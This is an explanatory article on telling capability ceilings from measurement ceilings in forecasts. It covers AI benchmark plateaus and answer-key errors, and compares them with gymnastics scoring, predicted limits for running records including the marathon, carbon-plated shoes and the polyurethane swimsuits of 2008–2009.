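# Capability ceilings and measurement ceilings in forecasts of AI progress

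## Why progress curves flatten

A progress curve plots the best result to date against time. In artificial intelligence, the results are mostly scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and forecasters extend the curves to estimate what later systems will be able to do. This is difficult when a curve flattens, because the cause may be unclear. Suppose the best AI systems score 47% on a test, 83% two years later, 92% two years after that, and then 94% and 94% again. AI may have stopped getting better at the task, or it may still be improving in ways the test can no longer measure.

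The first explanation is a *capability ceiling*, a limit on what the performer, whether an athlete or an AI system, can do, however it is measured. The second is a *measurement ceiling*, the highest score a test can register, so that any improvement beyond it doesn't show. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for a man of 150 kg and a man of 180 kg, but its maximum reading is not a limit on how much people can weigh.

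*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two further terms that describe the shape of a flat curve on an AI test but not its cause. *Stagnation* means that the top performers' scores have stopped diverging while still well below the test's maximum. *Saturation* means that this has happened close to the maximum. Stagnation often reflects a capability ceiling and saturation a measurement ceiling, but each can have the other cause. A test on which four questions in ten are broken will hold every system at 60%, which looks like stagnation, and a system that cannot get past 94% of a flawless test will look saturated.

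### How a benchmark produces a percentage

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark used as the reference point for measuring elevations. An AI benchmark has two main parts. The test dataset is a collection of tasks separate from the system's training data. The metric is the rule for judging whether each output is a success and combining the results, usually into a single number.

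*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a typical way to build and score a test. An expert in the field writes multiple-choice questions with four to six options each, and two other experts review every question against a fixed set of criteria. A system gets a question right only if it picks the correct option and no others. Its score is the percentage of questions it gets right, so 470 correct answers out of 500 make 94%.

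That figure can't go above 100%, and with four options it has a practical floor of about 25%, the score from blind guessing. It also counts all 30 lost points the same way, whatever the cause. The system may have been unable to solve some of the questions. Others may contain *answer-key errors*, where the official answer or grading rule is wrong and a correct response loses the point. These errors are common enough that researchers now build software to find them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks each official answer for correctness and completeness, looks for other valid answers, and inspects the grading scripts for tests that are too narrow.

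*Contamination*, by contrast, raises a system's score without any matching gain in ability. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the system's training data. For this reason, the multiple-choice questions described above all carry a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps researchers detect such leaks.

### The logistic curve and the logit

Test scores often trace an S over time, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

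p(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the score at time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. L is the *asymptote*, the level that the curve approaches but never passes. The midpoint t₀ is the date when the score is half of L and rising fastest. The growth rate k sets the steepness. The score takes about 4.4/k to rise from 10% to 90% of L, which is 4.4 years if k is 1 per year and 2.2 years if k is 2 per year.

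Forecasters mostly want to know the ceiling, L, but early data provide very little information about it. Long before the midpoint t₀, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, L·e^(k(t − t₀)), in which doubling L and moving the midpoint later by 0.69/k cancel out exactly. Scores that will level off at 50% can therefore follow the same path for the first few years as scores that will level off at 100%. Once the curve has flattened, forecasters can read L off the chart, but the formula doesn't explain what caused the ceiling.

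The logit undoes the S. For a score p it is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0. A score of 90% means odds of nine to one and a logit of 2.2, and a score of 99% has a logit of 4.6. The nine points from 90% to 99% are thus a larger change in logit than the forty points from 50% to 90%. This makes sense because a system that goes from 90% to 99% has cut its errors tenfold. If the ceiling L is 100%, the logit of a logistic curve is k(t − t₀), a straight line. Ability can then grow at a steady rate while the percentage flattens, merely because it cannot exceed 100.

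### Two worlds with the same curve

The logit scale allows a worked example in which the two kinds of ceiling produce identical scores. Give every AI system an ability and every question a difficulty, both in logits, and let the chance of a right answer be

1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the Rasch model, which is used in testing, a system whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. This example ignores lucky guesses and starts with a test on which every question has difficulty 0.

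In world A, ability rises by one logit a year without limit, but 6% of the answer key is wrong, and right answers to those questions get no credit. The score is then 0.94 times the formula above, and it levels off at 94%. In world B, the answer key is correct, but ability grows more slowly over time and stops at 2.75 logits. Since ln(0.94/0.06) is 2.75, the score in world B also levels off at 94%. The table below uses a path for world B's ability that makes the scores in the two worlds equal in every year. The last two columns show scores on a harder test, with every question at difficulty 3 and a correct answer key.

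| Year | Ability, world A | Ability, world B | First test, both worlds | Harder test, world A | Harder test, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.07 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 47% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 83% | 27% | 19% |
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.49 | 92% | 73% | 37% |
| 8 | 6.00 | 2.71 | 94% | 95% | 43% |
| 10 | 8.00 | 2.75 | 94% | 99% | 44% |

Fitting curves to the first test's data cannot distinguish these worlds, because the data are the same in both. Taking logits of the raw scores does not help either, because the logit of 94% is 2.75, which is the ability in world B but far from the ability in world A. A forecaster could recover the true ability in world A by dividing each score by 0.94 before taking the logit, but only if she already knew that 6% of the answer key was wrong.

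Even that correction soon fails in practice. Between year 6 and year 10, ability in world A rises by four logits and the score by 1.7 points, or about eight questions in 500. In principle the score still reflects the improvement, but if each score comes from a separate draw of 500 questions, the sampling error in the difference between them is about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the improvement itself.

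The harder test distinguishes the two worlds. In world B, scores stall at 44%, because an ability of 2.75 against a difficulty of 3 gives 1/(1 + e^0.25). In world A, scores pass 44% before year 5 and rise to 99%. The harder test has a better answer key than the first, but even with the same 6% error rate, scores in world A would level off at 94%, still far above those in world B. If 56% of the harder test's key were wrong, however, scores in world A would level off at 44%, the same score world B reaches with a sound key, and a forecaster who did not know how accurate the key was could not tell which world she was in.

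The example also assumes that both tests can be placed on one scale of difficulty. Statisticians can do this by comparing how the same systems do on many questions. In its report 800-3, NIST, the US government's measurement institute, estimated the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks.

### Seconds and the perfect 10

Timed sports avoid half of this problem. A stopwatch has no top mark, so a faster sprint can still register as a lower time. Berthelot, Sedeaud and colleagues (2015) point out in *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* that timing races to the millisecond would artificially produce new records while only sampling the same plateau in smaller steps. When a *record series* in running (the sequence of best results so far) goes flat, the cause has to be the runners or their circumstances, such as training,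 money or drug testing.

Gymnastics is different because judges award the score, and the rules used to cap it at 10. In Montreal in July 1976, the 14-year-old Romanian Nadia Comaneci earned the first perfect 10 in Olympic competition, on the uneven bars (The Canadian Press, *Olympic great Comaneci returns to Montreal, where her perfect 10 changed gymnastics*, 2026). The scoreboard showed 1.00 because it had only three digits. According to Marsden, in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, the timing company had asked the organisers before the Games whether gymnastics needed three digits or four, and they had settled on three. The board therefore had a measurement ceiling of 9.99, just below the judges' maximum.

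Comaneci's routine that day was a compulsory one, which every gymnast in the competition had to perform. When the moves are fixed, a mark out of 10 is a reasonable measure of how well each gymnast performs them. The cap caused problems in the optional routines, where gymnasts choose their own moves. Ellenberg (2008), a mathematician writing in *Slate*, explained that judges began from a base of 8.4 points for men or 8.8 for women, added bonuses for difficulty up to a maximum of 10, and then subtracted for mistakes. In the last years of the old rules, nearly all elite gymnasts performed routines hard enough to begin from 10.0, so any further difficulty earned them nothing.

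So the best gymnasts kept improving, but their scores could not rise with them. The cap also distorted who won. Dvora Meyers, who wrote a history of the perfect 10, gave an example in WCLK's *How The 'Perfect 10' Became A Thing Of The Past In Gymnastics* (2016). At the 1992 Olympics, a vault with two twists was worth no more than a vault with one, so a gymnast who took a small step after landing the harder vault lost to one who landed the easier vault cleanly. Princeton CITP's *Gymnastics Scores and Grade Inflation* (2008), a blog post, observed that a gymnast could always, in principle, surpass a 10.0 by adding one more flip and performing it just as flawlessly. Someone who watched only the scores would have thought the sport was near perfection, even though gymnasts were still adding twists.

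Pressure for reform grew after disputes over the judging at the 2004 Olympics, and the sport's international federation introduced a new scoring system in January 2006, according to USA Gymnastics, the American governing body. One panel of judges now adds up the difficulty of the routine, with no preset maximum. A second panel starts from 10 and deducts for errors, and the two numbers are added to give the score. An international judge told Ellenberg that the aim was partly to "prevent us from outgrowing the rules". By the 2008 Olympics, medal-winning scores were around 16.

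The new scale still had a maximum. Ellenberg noted that only a routine's ten hardest elements counted, each worth at most 0.7 points at the time, plus small bonuses for linking them. But no gymnast came close to that total, and a ceiling matters only once performers reach it. American junior gymnastics for girls could keep the old 10-point maximum for the same reason.

The reform made scores harder to compare over time. The federation revises the value of each skill every four-year Olympic cycle, so a 16 from one cycle and a 16 from the next may reward different routines, whereas a time of ten seconds over 100 metres means the same in any year. An open-ended score can show improvement that a capped one hides, but it can still be a poor record of progress if the people who maintain it keep changing what a point is worth.

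### What a misread ceiling does to a forecast

In year 8, a forecaster sees the same plateau at 94% in both worlds and has to predict the score on the harder test before anyone has run it. If she attributes the plateau to a capability ceiling, she will predict 43%, which is 52 points too low in world A, where the score turns out to be 95%. If she attributes it to errors in the answer key and assumes that ability has kept improving at its old pace, she will predict 95%, which is 52 points too high in world B, where the score turns out to be 43%.

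Forecasters have made both mistakes. In AI, the more familiar one is seeing a false capability ceiling, because a flat score on an old test is easily mistaken for a technology that has stopped improving. Sprinting provides an extreme example of missing a real ceiling. Berthelot and colleagues describe a much-disputed model, published in 2004, that fitted a straight line to the world records for the 100 metres. Extended far enough into the future, the line reaches a time of zero seconds.

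A single new record beyond a predicted limit refutes it immediately. A mistaken forecast of further progress is harder to refute, because its defender can always explain many flat years by saying that the next improvement is late.

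## Running records and the limits predicted for them

In 1965 the Oxford physiologist B.B. Lloyd extended the trend in past running records and forecast a mile in 3:41 by the year 2000. The record at the time was 3:53.6. By 2000 it was 3:43.13, according to Gizmodo's *Mile Run in 3:41 by Year 2000 (1965)*, so Lloyd's forecast was about two seconds too fast. Extending a trend can give accurate forecasts for decades if whatever drives the trend continues.

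In 1992 Whipp and Ward, two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast in *Nature* that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998. They drew a straight line through each sex's records and looked for where the lines met. A University of Waterloo teaching handout (Cherry, 1995) shows such lines crossing at 2:01:59. No man ran a marathon that fast until 2018, and the women's record, Ruth Chepngetich's 2:09:56 from 2024, is still eight minutes slower than that. Chepngetich has since received a three-year ban for a positive drug test (220 Triathlon, *How likely was Sabastian Sawe's world record at the London Marathon*, 2026).

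The trend line for women's marathon times was steep because women were just getting into the event, a source of improvement that could not last. Most marathons did not let women run until the 1970s, and Outside's *How Likely Is a Sub-Two Hour Marathon in 2020?* reports that the women's best fell from 3:37 in 1963 to 2:38 in 1975. That drop had little to do with what would later take a trained professional from 2:15 to 2:10.

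Linear extrapolation can also underestimate the pace of progress. The speed of the men's marathon record rose almost linearly from 1970, and Downey extended that line in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon* to predict a two-hour marathon in 2036, plus or minus five years. A later record moved the estimate to 2033, plus or minus six, and using only the data since 1998 gave 2032, plus or minus five. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran 1:59:30 in London in April 2026, earlier than all of those ranges.

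A straight-line trend in running records must eventually fail because it leads to impossible speeds. Deakin (1967), in *Estimating Bounds on Athletic Performance*, started from the definition of a record. Record times never increase and cannot fall below zero, so they must converge to a limit. Other writers had already proposed estimating that limit by fitting curves to past records. Deakin's argument is sound, but it holds equally well whether the limit for the mile is 3:40 or 3:00, so forecasters have to rely on the curve for everything they want to know.

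### The flattened S-curve

Nevill and Whyte (2005), in *Are there limits to running world records?*, took the records for middle- and long-distance running in the twentieth century and converted them to speeds. They then fitted a logistic curve to each event. An ordinary logistic curve rises from zero, but runners in 1900 were not standing still, so the S has to start at a respectable speed and climb only a little way above it. One way to write such a flattened S is

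v(t) = v₀ + (v∞ − v₀) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where v₀ is the speed before the improvement began, v∞ is the asymptote, and k and t₀ set the steepness and the midpoint as before.

These curves fitted the records significantly better than straight lines did. They also matched a plausible history in which speeds rose slowly at the start of the century and quickly in the middle, when sport became professional and more scientific, before new records became less frequent towards the end. The fitted asymptotes put men's records within 1 to 3% of their limits. For the women's 1500 metres, Nevill and Whyte suggested that the record at the time, 3:50.46 (6.51 metres per second), might already be the limit.

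Faith Kipyegon of Kenya has since run 3:48.68, in Eugene on 5 July 2025. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, confirmed the time in a press release, *Ratified* (2025). Her run was 1.78 seconds, or about 0.8%, faster than the supposed limit. She also improved on her own 3:49.04 from the year before and won the race by almost three seconds.

Progress in the women's 1500 metres had seemed to be over partly because of when the old record was set. That record, 3:50.46, dated from 1993, when Chinese women produced a third of the top performances in athletics, a share no country has matched since. Berthelot and colleagues, who give that figure in a 2015 review, suggest that doping may explain the burst of fast times in the 1990s. Whatever the cause, a record far ahead of its time makes the following years look flat, and a curve fitted to the series levels off towards that record as if runners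 had reached their limit.

The forecast for men has had mixed results. The mile record has improved by only 0.2% since 2005, well inside the predicted margin. The marathon record was 2:04:55 when the paper came out and has since come down by 4.3%, more than the margin that Nevill and Whyte gave men's records as a group. Their statistical test could not have revealed this problem, because it compared an S-curve with a straight line. The S-curve fit better because progress had slowed, which is good evidence of a slowdown but little evidence of where the records will level off.

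### One formula for 147 events

Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, applied the same idea to every measurable Olympic event. They collected 3,263 world records set from 1896 to 2007 in 147 events across athletics, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting. Since records tend to come in bursts, they split each event's history into periods and fitted a separate curve to each. To find the periods, they fitted a curve to the first three records, added later records one at a time, and started a new period where the quality of the fit peaked. Events averaged about two and a half periods, and each period averaged nine records and lasted 25.8 years on average.

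Within a period the formula was a decaying exponential:

y(t) = Δ·e^(−at) + b

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, a sets how sharply the curve bends, b is the asymptote, and Δ is the improvement between the first and last records of the period. On average, the curves accounted for 91% of the variation in the records. The records began at 75% of their estimated asymptotes and had reached 99% by 2007.

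Berthelot and colleagues forecast when the record in each of 125 events would come within 0.05% of its asymptote, a margin of about four seconds in a marathon. An eighth of the records had already done so by 2007, and the forecast was that half would by 2027 and 90% by 2068. They concluded that the "human species' physiological frontiers will be reached in one generation".

Some of this result comes from the formula itself. The curve starts at b + Δ and can never fall by more than Δ, which is the amount the records have already fallen. Suppose a marathon record comes down from 2:10 to 2:05 during a period, so that Δ is five minutes. A curve that starts at 2:10 must level off at 2:05, the current record. To level off at 2:03, it would have to start at 2:08, two minutes faster than the first record in the data, and it would fit the data less well. The formula can therefore predict only a little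 further improvement, whatever the runners are capable of. Berthelot and colleagues state that the equation assumes the records will reach an asymptote within a given span.

Their own error estimates were also much wider than the headline suggested. The average interval on an asymptote was plus or minus 2.28%, about 45 times the 0.05% threshold. The interval for the year in which half of the records would be within 0.05% of their asymptotes ran from 2002 to 2120.

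### The records of 2026

The forecast's date has nearly arrived, and several records were set in 2026. World Athletics' *Ratified* of July 2026 lists Sawe's marathon and a pole vault of 6.31 metres by Armand Duplantis. *Ratified* of September lists a new record for the 110 metres hurdles, and *Ratified* of November adds two more hurdles records and one for the mile. The table compares these marks, and Kipyegon's from 2025, with the records at the end of 2007. It omits the mile, which was not in the 2008 data because it is not an Olympic event.

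| Event | Record at end of 2007 | Record in 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's marathon | 2:04:26 | 1:59:30 | 4.0% |
| Men's pole vault | 6.14 m | 6.31 m | 2.8% |
| Men's 400 m hurdles | 46.78 | 45.80 | 2.1% |
| Men's 110 m hurdles | 12.88 | 12.75 | 1.0% |
| Women's 100 m hurdles | 12.21 | 12.09 | 1.0% |
| Women's 1500 m | 3:50.46 | 3:48.68 | 0.8% |

A list of broken records proves little by itself, because the forecast was about half of all events. Its meaning is not entirely clear, but on one reading, half of the 2007 records would improve by no more than 0.05% over the next twenty years. On that reading, the forecast has failed for running. Records have improved by more than 0.05% since 2007 in at least ten of the eleven individual men's events on the Olympic programme and at least seven of the eleven women's events. The women's records that have lasted longest, in the 100,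 200, 400 and 800 metres, all date from the 1980s.

On the other reading, records could keep improving until 2027, but half of them would by then be within 0.05% of their limits. Nobody can observe a limit directly, but records can be compared with the predicted limits. In 2007 the average record was about 1% from its predicted limit. A marathon limit 1% below the 2007 record would have been 2:03:11, and 2.28% below that is 2:00:23. Sawe has run almost a minute faster than 2:00:23.

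The mile gives better support to the idea of a ceiling. Hicham El Guerrouj's record of 3:43.13 stood from July 1999 until Josh Kerr ran 3:42.66 in London on 18 July 2026. Eight days earlier, Emmanuel Wanyonyi had lowered the 1000 metres record, also set in 1999, from 2:11.96 to 2:11.83. After 27 years, the two records improved by 0.2% and 0.1%. Runners near a limit would break records this rarely and by such small margins, but *Evolution of Athletic Records*, by Gembris, Taylor and Suter, shows that chance alone can keep producing records when runners are not improving at all.

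A record changes only when somebody beats it, so the standard of milers could have fallen after 1999 and then risen for years while the record stayed the same. Berthelot and colleagues therefore also looked at the ten best performers of each year in 70 running, field and swimming events, and found that these marks had flattened too. They accepted that marathon times might still have some room to improve, but argued that a few exceptional record-breakers did not alter the pattern.

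The London marathon is hard to explain that way, because the top three finishers all beat the previous world record of 2:00:35. Yomif Kejelcha finished second in 1:59:41, and Jacob Kiplimo came third in 2:00:28. In August, Kejelcha ran a half marathon in 56:51, 39 seconds faster than the record had been in 2024. The leading runners in long road races have become faster as a group.

### Four limits for the men's marathon

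People have predicted more limits for the marathon than for any other event, using quite different methods. In 1981 Ron Hill, a leading British marathon runner, thought two hours five minutes was a realistic limit, according to an Outside article on such predictions. The first formal estimates were based on physiology.

In *Modeling* (1991), Michael Joyner calculated how fast someone could run a marathon with the best laboratory values reported for three quantities. The first was maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a body can use, which Joyner set at 84 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. The second was the share of that uptake the runner could sustain for the whole race, which Joyner set at 85%. This share depends on the lactate threshold, the effort beyond which lactate builds up in the blood. The third was running economy, the oxygen needed to run at a given speed, which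 Joyner used to convert the oxygen supply into a pace. The calculated time was 1:57:58, when the record was 2:06:50.

Eighty-five per cent of 84 is 71.4 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute. At that rate, a runner who finishes a marathon in 1:57:58 uses about 200 millilitres per kilogram on each kilometre. The calculation does not use past records, so a plateau in them does not affect the result. It does assume that no future runner or equipment will improve on the three inputs.

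John Einmahl and Jan Magnus, econometricians at Tilburg University, used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events. Their paper, *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), which a journal published in 2008, ignores the order in which athletes set their times. It uses the personal bests of a large number of top athletes and asks where the distribution of those bests ends. Take speeds rather than times, so that better means higher. For speeds above some high threshold, the chance that a runner exceeds the threshold by more than x is approximately

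(1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ measures how spread out the fastest speeds are and γ describes the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, this chance falls to zero at x = σ/|γ|, and that point is the limit. Tilburg University's *The 100 metres can be run in 9.29* announced the result for the sprint. For the men's marathon the estimate was 2:04:06, only 49 seconds below the record at the time, and Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008.

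Denny (2008), in *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans*, fitted three statistical models to racing results and found a definable maximum speed for each species. Breeders have selected greyhounds and thoroughbreds for speed over many generations, so if those animals still stop getting faster, a biological ceiling is a reasonable explanation. For the men's marathon, Denny expected runners to take between 2 minutes 7 seconds and 4 minutes 23 seconds off Gebrselassie's record, according to the journal's summary, *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s* (2008). Gebrselassie held two successive records around then, 2:04:26 and 2:03:59. Even counting from the faster one, Denny's fastest predicted time is 1:59:36, six seconds slower than Sawe's time.

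Women marathon runners had already beaten another of Denny's predicted limits. A correction to the summary put that limit at about 2:15, and the ratified record is more than five minutes faster. The men's 100 metres record, Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds from 2009, is still slower than Denny's predicted limit of 9.48 seconds.

Simon Angus, an economist at Monash University, fitted a curve to official marathon records since 1950. His 2019 analysis put the chance of an official two-hour marathon at 10% in May 2032 and 25% in 2054, according to Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032*. It put the limiting time, defined as one with only a 10% chance of ever being beaten, at 1:58:05. That was seven seconds from Joyner's figure, which came from an entirely different method, and *Outside* magazine called the convergence intriguing.

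| Estimate | Method | Limit | Record when made | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyner, 1991 | Physiology | 1:57:58 | 2:06:50 | No |
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 | Extreme values of personal bests | 2:04:06 | 2:04:55 | Yes, in 2008 |
| Denny, 2008 | Statistical models of race results | 1:59:36 at the fastest | 2:04:26 or 2:03:59 | Yes, in 2026 |
| Angus, 2019 | Curve fitted to records | 1:58:05 | 2:01:39 | No, but since revised |

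The convergence did not last. After Kelvin Kiptum's 2:00:35 in 2023, Angus refitted the model and the limit dropped to 1:55:40. With Sawe's run included, it is now 1:54:00, as Angus explains in Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*. Between 2019 and 2026 the record fell by 2 minutes 9 seconds and the estimated limit by 4 minutes 5 seconds, so the gap between them widened.

### Why a fitted limit is so uncertain

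An estimate that moves four minutes when three new records arrive was never very firm. The trouble is that a slowly flattening curve can be heading for many different limits, and the differences between them show up mainly in the future. Take two exponential curves for a marathon record, in minutes, with t in years:

Curve 1: 120 + 5·e^(−0.05t)

Curve 2: 117 + 7.82·e^(−0.0251t)

The first levels off at two hours and the second at 1:57:00. In between, they look like this.

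| Year | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2:05:00 | 2:04:49 | 11 s |
| 10 | 2:03:02 | 2:03:05 | 3 s |
| 20 | 2:01:50 | 2:01:44 | 6 s |
| 40 | 2:00:41 | 1:59:52 | 49 s |

The curves stay within 11 seconds of each other for twenty years because one curve's slower rate of decay almost exactly makes up for its more distant limit. Marathon records can fall by a minute or more at a time, depending on the weather, the course and which runners are fit, so no fitting method could reliably tell the two curves apart from twenty years of records. The gap would take another twenty years to become as large as the typical improvement in a new record.

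In *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*, Ortlund, Hudson and Martin (2012) fitted the same exponential formula to three similar lists of marathon times. All three curves fitted well, but they gave limits of 1:50:54, 1:52:56 and 1:54:15.

Extreme-value theory has the same problem. The limit lies σ/|γ| above the threshold, so a small error in a γ close to zero can double that distance, from five times σ at γ = −0.2 to ten times σ at γ = −0.1. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used a newer method and several fast times for each athlete to estimate the ultimate men's time at 9.56 seconds. Einmahl's earlier estimate was 9.29. In nineteen years the predicted limit went from almost half a second below the record of the day to 0.02 seconds below Bolt's.

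Published error bands tend to understate this problem. A high r², the usual measure of fit, means less for records than for most data, because a record series can only move in one direction and almost any smooth curve that moves the same way will fit it closely. The error band shows how precisely the data determine the curve if its formula is right, but it doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong. In the example above, someone who assumed the wrong rate of decay could report a very narrow band around the wrong limit.

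Forecasters also confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. Monash Lens' *How long before someone breaks the two-hour barrier in the men's marathon?* illustrates the difference with the Australian cricketer Don Bradman. A confidence interval covers an average, such as Bradman's mean score over a series of innings, while a prediction interval covers his next single innings and runs from 0 to 343.5 runs. The next marathon record is also a single event, so Angus used prediction intervals and quoted odds instead of one date.

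That was a real improvement, but the odds depend on how accurate the curve is. The 2019 version gave a two-hour marathon about a 1 in 34 chance in 2020 and 1 in 12 in 2030. With the records up to 2023 added, the same framework gave about a 1 in 4 chance for the day Sawe did it. The women's curve erred in the other direction, giving a 10% chance of a time under 2:10 in January 1996, 28 years before Chepngetich's run. Angus attributes the delay to barriers facing women runners in Africa. *Outside*'s explanation is that the women's data begin in 1963 and include the same one-time rush of new entrants that spoiled the straight-line forecasts.

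### Shoes and "present conditions"

In 2017, Nike released the Vaporfly 4%, a shoe with a carbon-fibre plate in thick, springy foam, named for the 4% energy saving it was supposed to give. Running economy is one of the three inputs to Joyner's model, so better shoes can change the limit it predicts. If a runner needed 4% less oxygen per kilometre and all of that saving turned into speed, the limit of 1:57:58 would become about 1:53:15. The real gain would be smaller because air resistance grows with speed, but the limit Joyner worked out for the shoes of 1991 would still be somewhat faster with today's shoes.

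*Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) applied extreme-value theory to the top performances from 2001 to 2019, at distances from 10 kilometres to the marathon, and found significant evidence that the new shoes improved them. The shoes raised the probability of a new men's marathon record in 2021 by 10%. An official sub-two-hour marathon was still very unlikely that year, but its probability passed 10% by 2025. Angus's curve, which had no term for shoes, reached 10% seven years later. Neither forecast gave a date on which the barrier would fall, but the one that allowed for shoes reached 10% much closer to the right time.

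Records since then are consistent with this. The men's marathon record has improved by 2.8% since 2017 and the half marathon record by 2.6%, against 0.2% for the mile. This is only suggestive, because comparing results before and after 2017 cannot completely separate the possible causes. Shoe companies have also put new foams into track spikes, and marathon runners have learned to take in more fuel during the race. Larger prizes have drawn the best track runners to the marathon at a younger age since before the shoes existed. Angus lists fuelling, weather and the pressure from Kejelcha alongside shoes as reasons for Sawe's time.

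The researchers who calculated limits can defend them by pointing to the conditions they assumed. Berthelot and colleagues wrote in 2008 that their forecast held with "present conditions prevailing". Einmahl and Magnus more explicitly defined their ultimate record as what is possible now, given today's knowledge, equipment and drug laws. On that definition, a man who beats their limit of 2:04:06 in carbon-plated shoes does not refute it, because it applied to a runner in the shoes of 2006. A similar defence applies to swimming, where athletes in full-body suits broke most of the records in 2008 and 2009.

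The defence is logically fair, and it is convincing for Einmahl and Magnus because they never claimed to forecast the future. It is less convincing for anyone who attached a date to a predicted limit. If changed conditions can excuse every broken limit, no record could ever show that a limit was wrong. Most people who ask how fast humans will run also want to know about future runners, in whatever shoes they will have.

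The 2008 data also gave reason to expect that conditions would not hold. Berthelot and colleagues had found that events went through two or three periods on average, each with its own curve, and that these periods lasted an average of 25.8 years. They linked some of the breaks between periods to wars, rule changes and new techniques. A forecast for 2027 depended on the final period in each event lasting another twenty years. Going by their averages, many of the 125 events were due for a new curve before the old one reached its limit.

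## Swimming records and the polyurethane suits

Better shoes probably helped runners break the predicted marathon limits, but runners still wear them, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the shoes. Swimmers adopted polyurethane suits in 2008 and 2009, and then the sport's international federation, FINA (now World Aquatics), banned them. Comparing times before, during and after the suits' use gives a fairly good estimate of how much they helped.

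*Are there limits to swimming world records?* (Nevill, Whyte and colleagues, 2007) applied the flattened S-curve that Nevill and Whyte had used for running to swimming. The data were men's and women's record speeds from May 1957 onwards over 100, 200 and 400 metres in front crawl, the stroke used in freestyle races. Speeds had risen quickly in the 1960s and 1970s and were reaching a plateau by 2007. The men's 100 metres record, for example, fell by 9.5% between 1957 and 1976, from 54.6 seconds to 49.44, but by only another 3.2% over the next 31 years, to 47.84.

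In March 2008, Nevill's university used this to forecast that swimmers were unlikely to break world records at that summer's Games. The forecast was the headline of the University of Wolverhampton's press release, *Beijing Olympics*. Nevill pointed out that progress had slowed over the previous decade despite better pools and costumes, and took this as support for the idea that "humans are approaching the limit" in freestyle. He suggested that swimmers and coaches had already learned most of the useful training techniques, and that drug control had tightened.

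On 21 March 2008 Alain Bernard of France broke the men's 100 metres record, which had stood since 2000, and he broke it again the next day. Swimmers set 25 world records in Beijing that August. *High-Speed Swimsuits and Their Historical Development in Competitive Swimming* (Trinidad Morales, Tamayo Fajardo and González-García, 2019) reports that swimmers wearing Speedo's LZR Racer, which had gone on sale in February, set 23 of them. Swimmers set 43 more at the 2009 world championships in Rome. By then only about 5% of the elite men in one study of the meet wore the full-length LZR, because most had moved to newer suits made entirely of polyurethane, a rubbery plastic.

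### The size of the jumps

Geoffroy Berthelot's group, which had forecast in 2008 that Olympic records would reach their limits within a generation, measured the effect of the suits in *Technology and swimming* (2010). For each of 34 events, they averaged the best times of the world's top ten swimmers in every year from 1990 to 2009. For each year, they then counted the events in which the average had changed by a statistically significant amount since the year before. Three years stood out, and each coincided with a new kind of suit.

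| Year | New suits | Men's gain | Women's gain | Events with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Full-body textile | 0.74% | 1.00% | 9 men's, 13 women's |
| 2008 | Textile with polyurethane panels | 1.16% | 0.97% | 13 men's, 13 women's |
| 2009 | All polyurethane | 0.68% | 0.27% | 9 men's, 3 women's |

The gains total 2.6% for men, or about 1.2 seconds in the 100-metre freestyle, and 2.2% for women. The journal version, *Technology & swimming*, put the total at more than 2.0% for both sexes, while the 2015 review by Berthelot and colleagues gave an average of 3%.

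The Olympic cycle may explain some of this gain, since 2000 and 2008 were Olympic years and the 2015 review found that top performances follow a four-year cycle of around 1%. But 1992, 1996 and 2004 were also Olympic years and had no comparable peak. The cycle can't explain the 2009 gain, which came the year after an Olympics.

### Athlete or equipment

Swimmers might also have improved in 2008 and 2009 for reasons unrelated to their suits. O'Connor and Vozenilek (2011), in *Is the athlete or the equipment?*, tried to rule those reasons out with race data from 1990 to 2010. They compared swimming with track and field, where better training and nutrition should also have improved results but athletes didn't wear polyurethane suits. They also considered rule changes, differences between men and women and between short and long events, a few exceptionally talented swimmers, and growth in participation.

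None of these accounted for the improvement, which left the suits as the remaining explanation. An argument by elimination can fail if the real cause is missing from the list. White (2011), in *Analysis shows now-banned technical swimsuits led to top swim performances in 2009*, reports that O'Connor concluded the suits had "played a significant role" in the 2009 records, but described the data as showing a "strong correlation".

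The ban provided a better test of whether the suits had made swimmers faster. From 1 January 2010, men's suits could cover only the area from the navel to the knee, and women's could not cover the neck or extend past the shoulders or below the knee. The rules quoted in Textile World's *The Rupp Report* (2009) also required fabric with a permeability of more than 80 litres per square metre per second, which a solid sheet of polyurethane cannot reach. A hidden cause could explain both the faster times in 2008 and any slowdown after the ban only if it disappeared when the rules changed.

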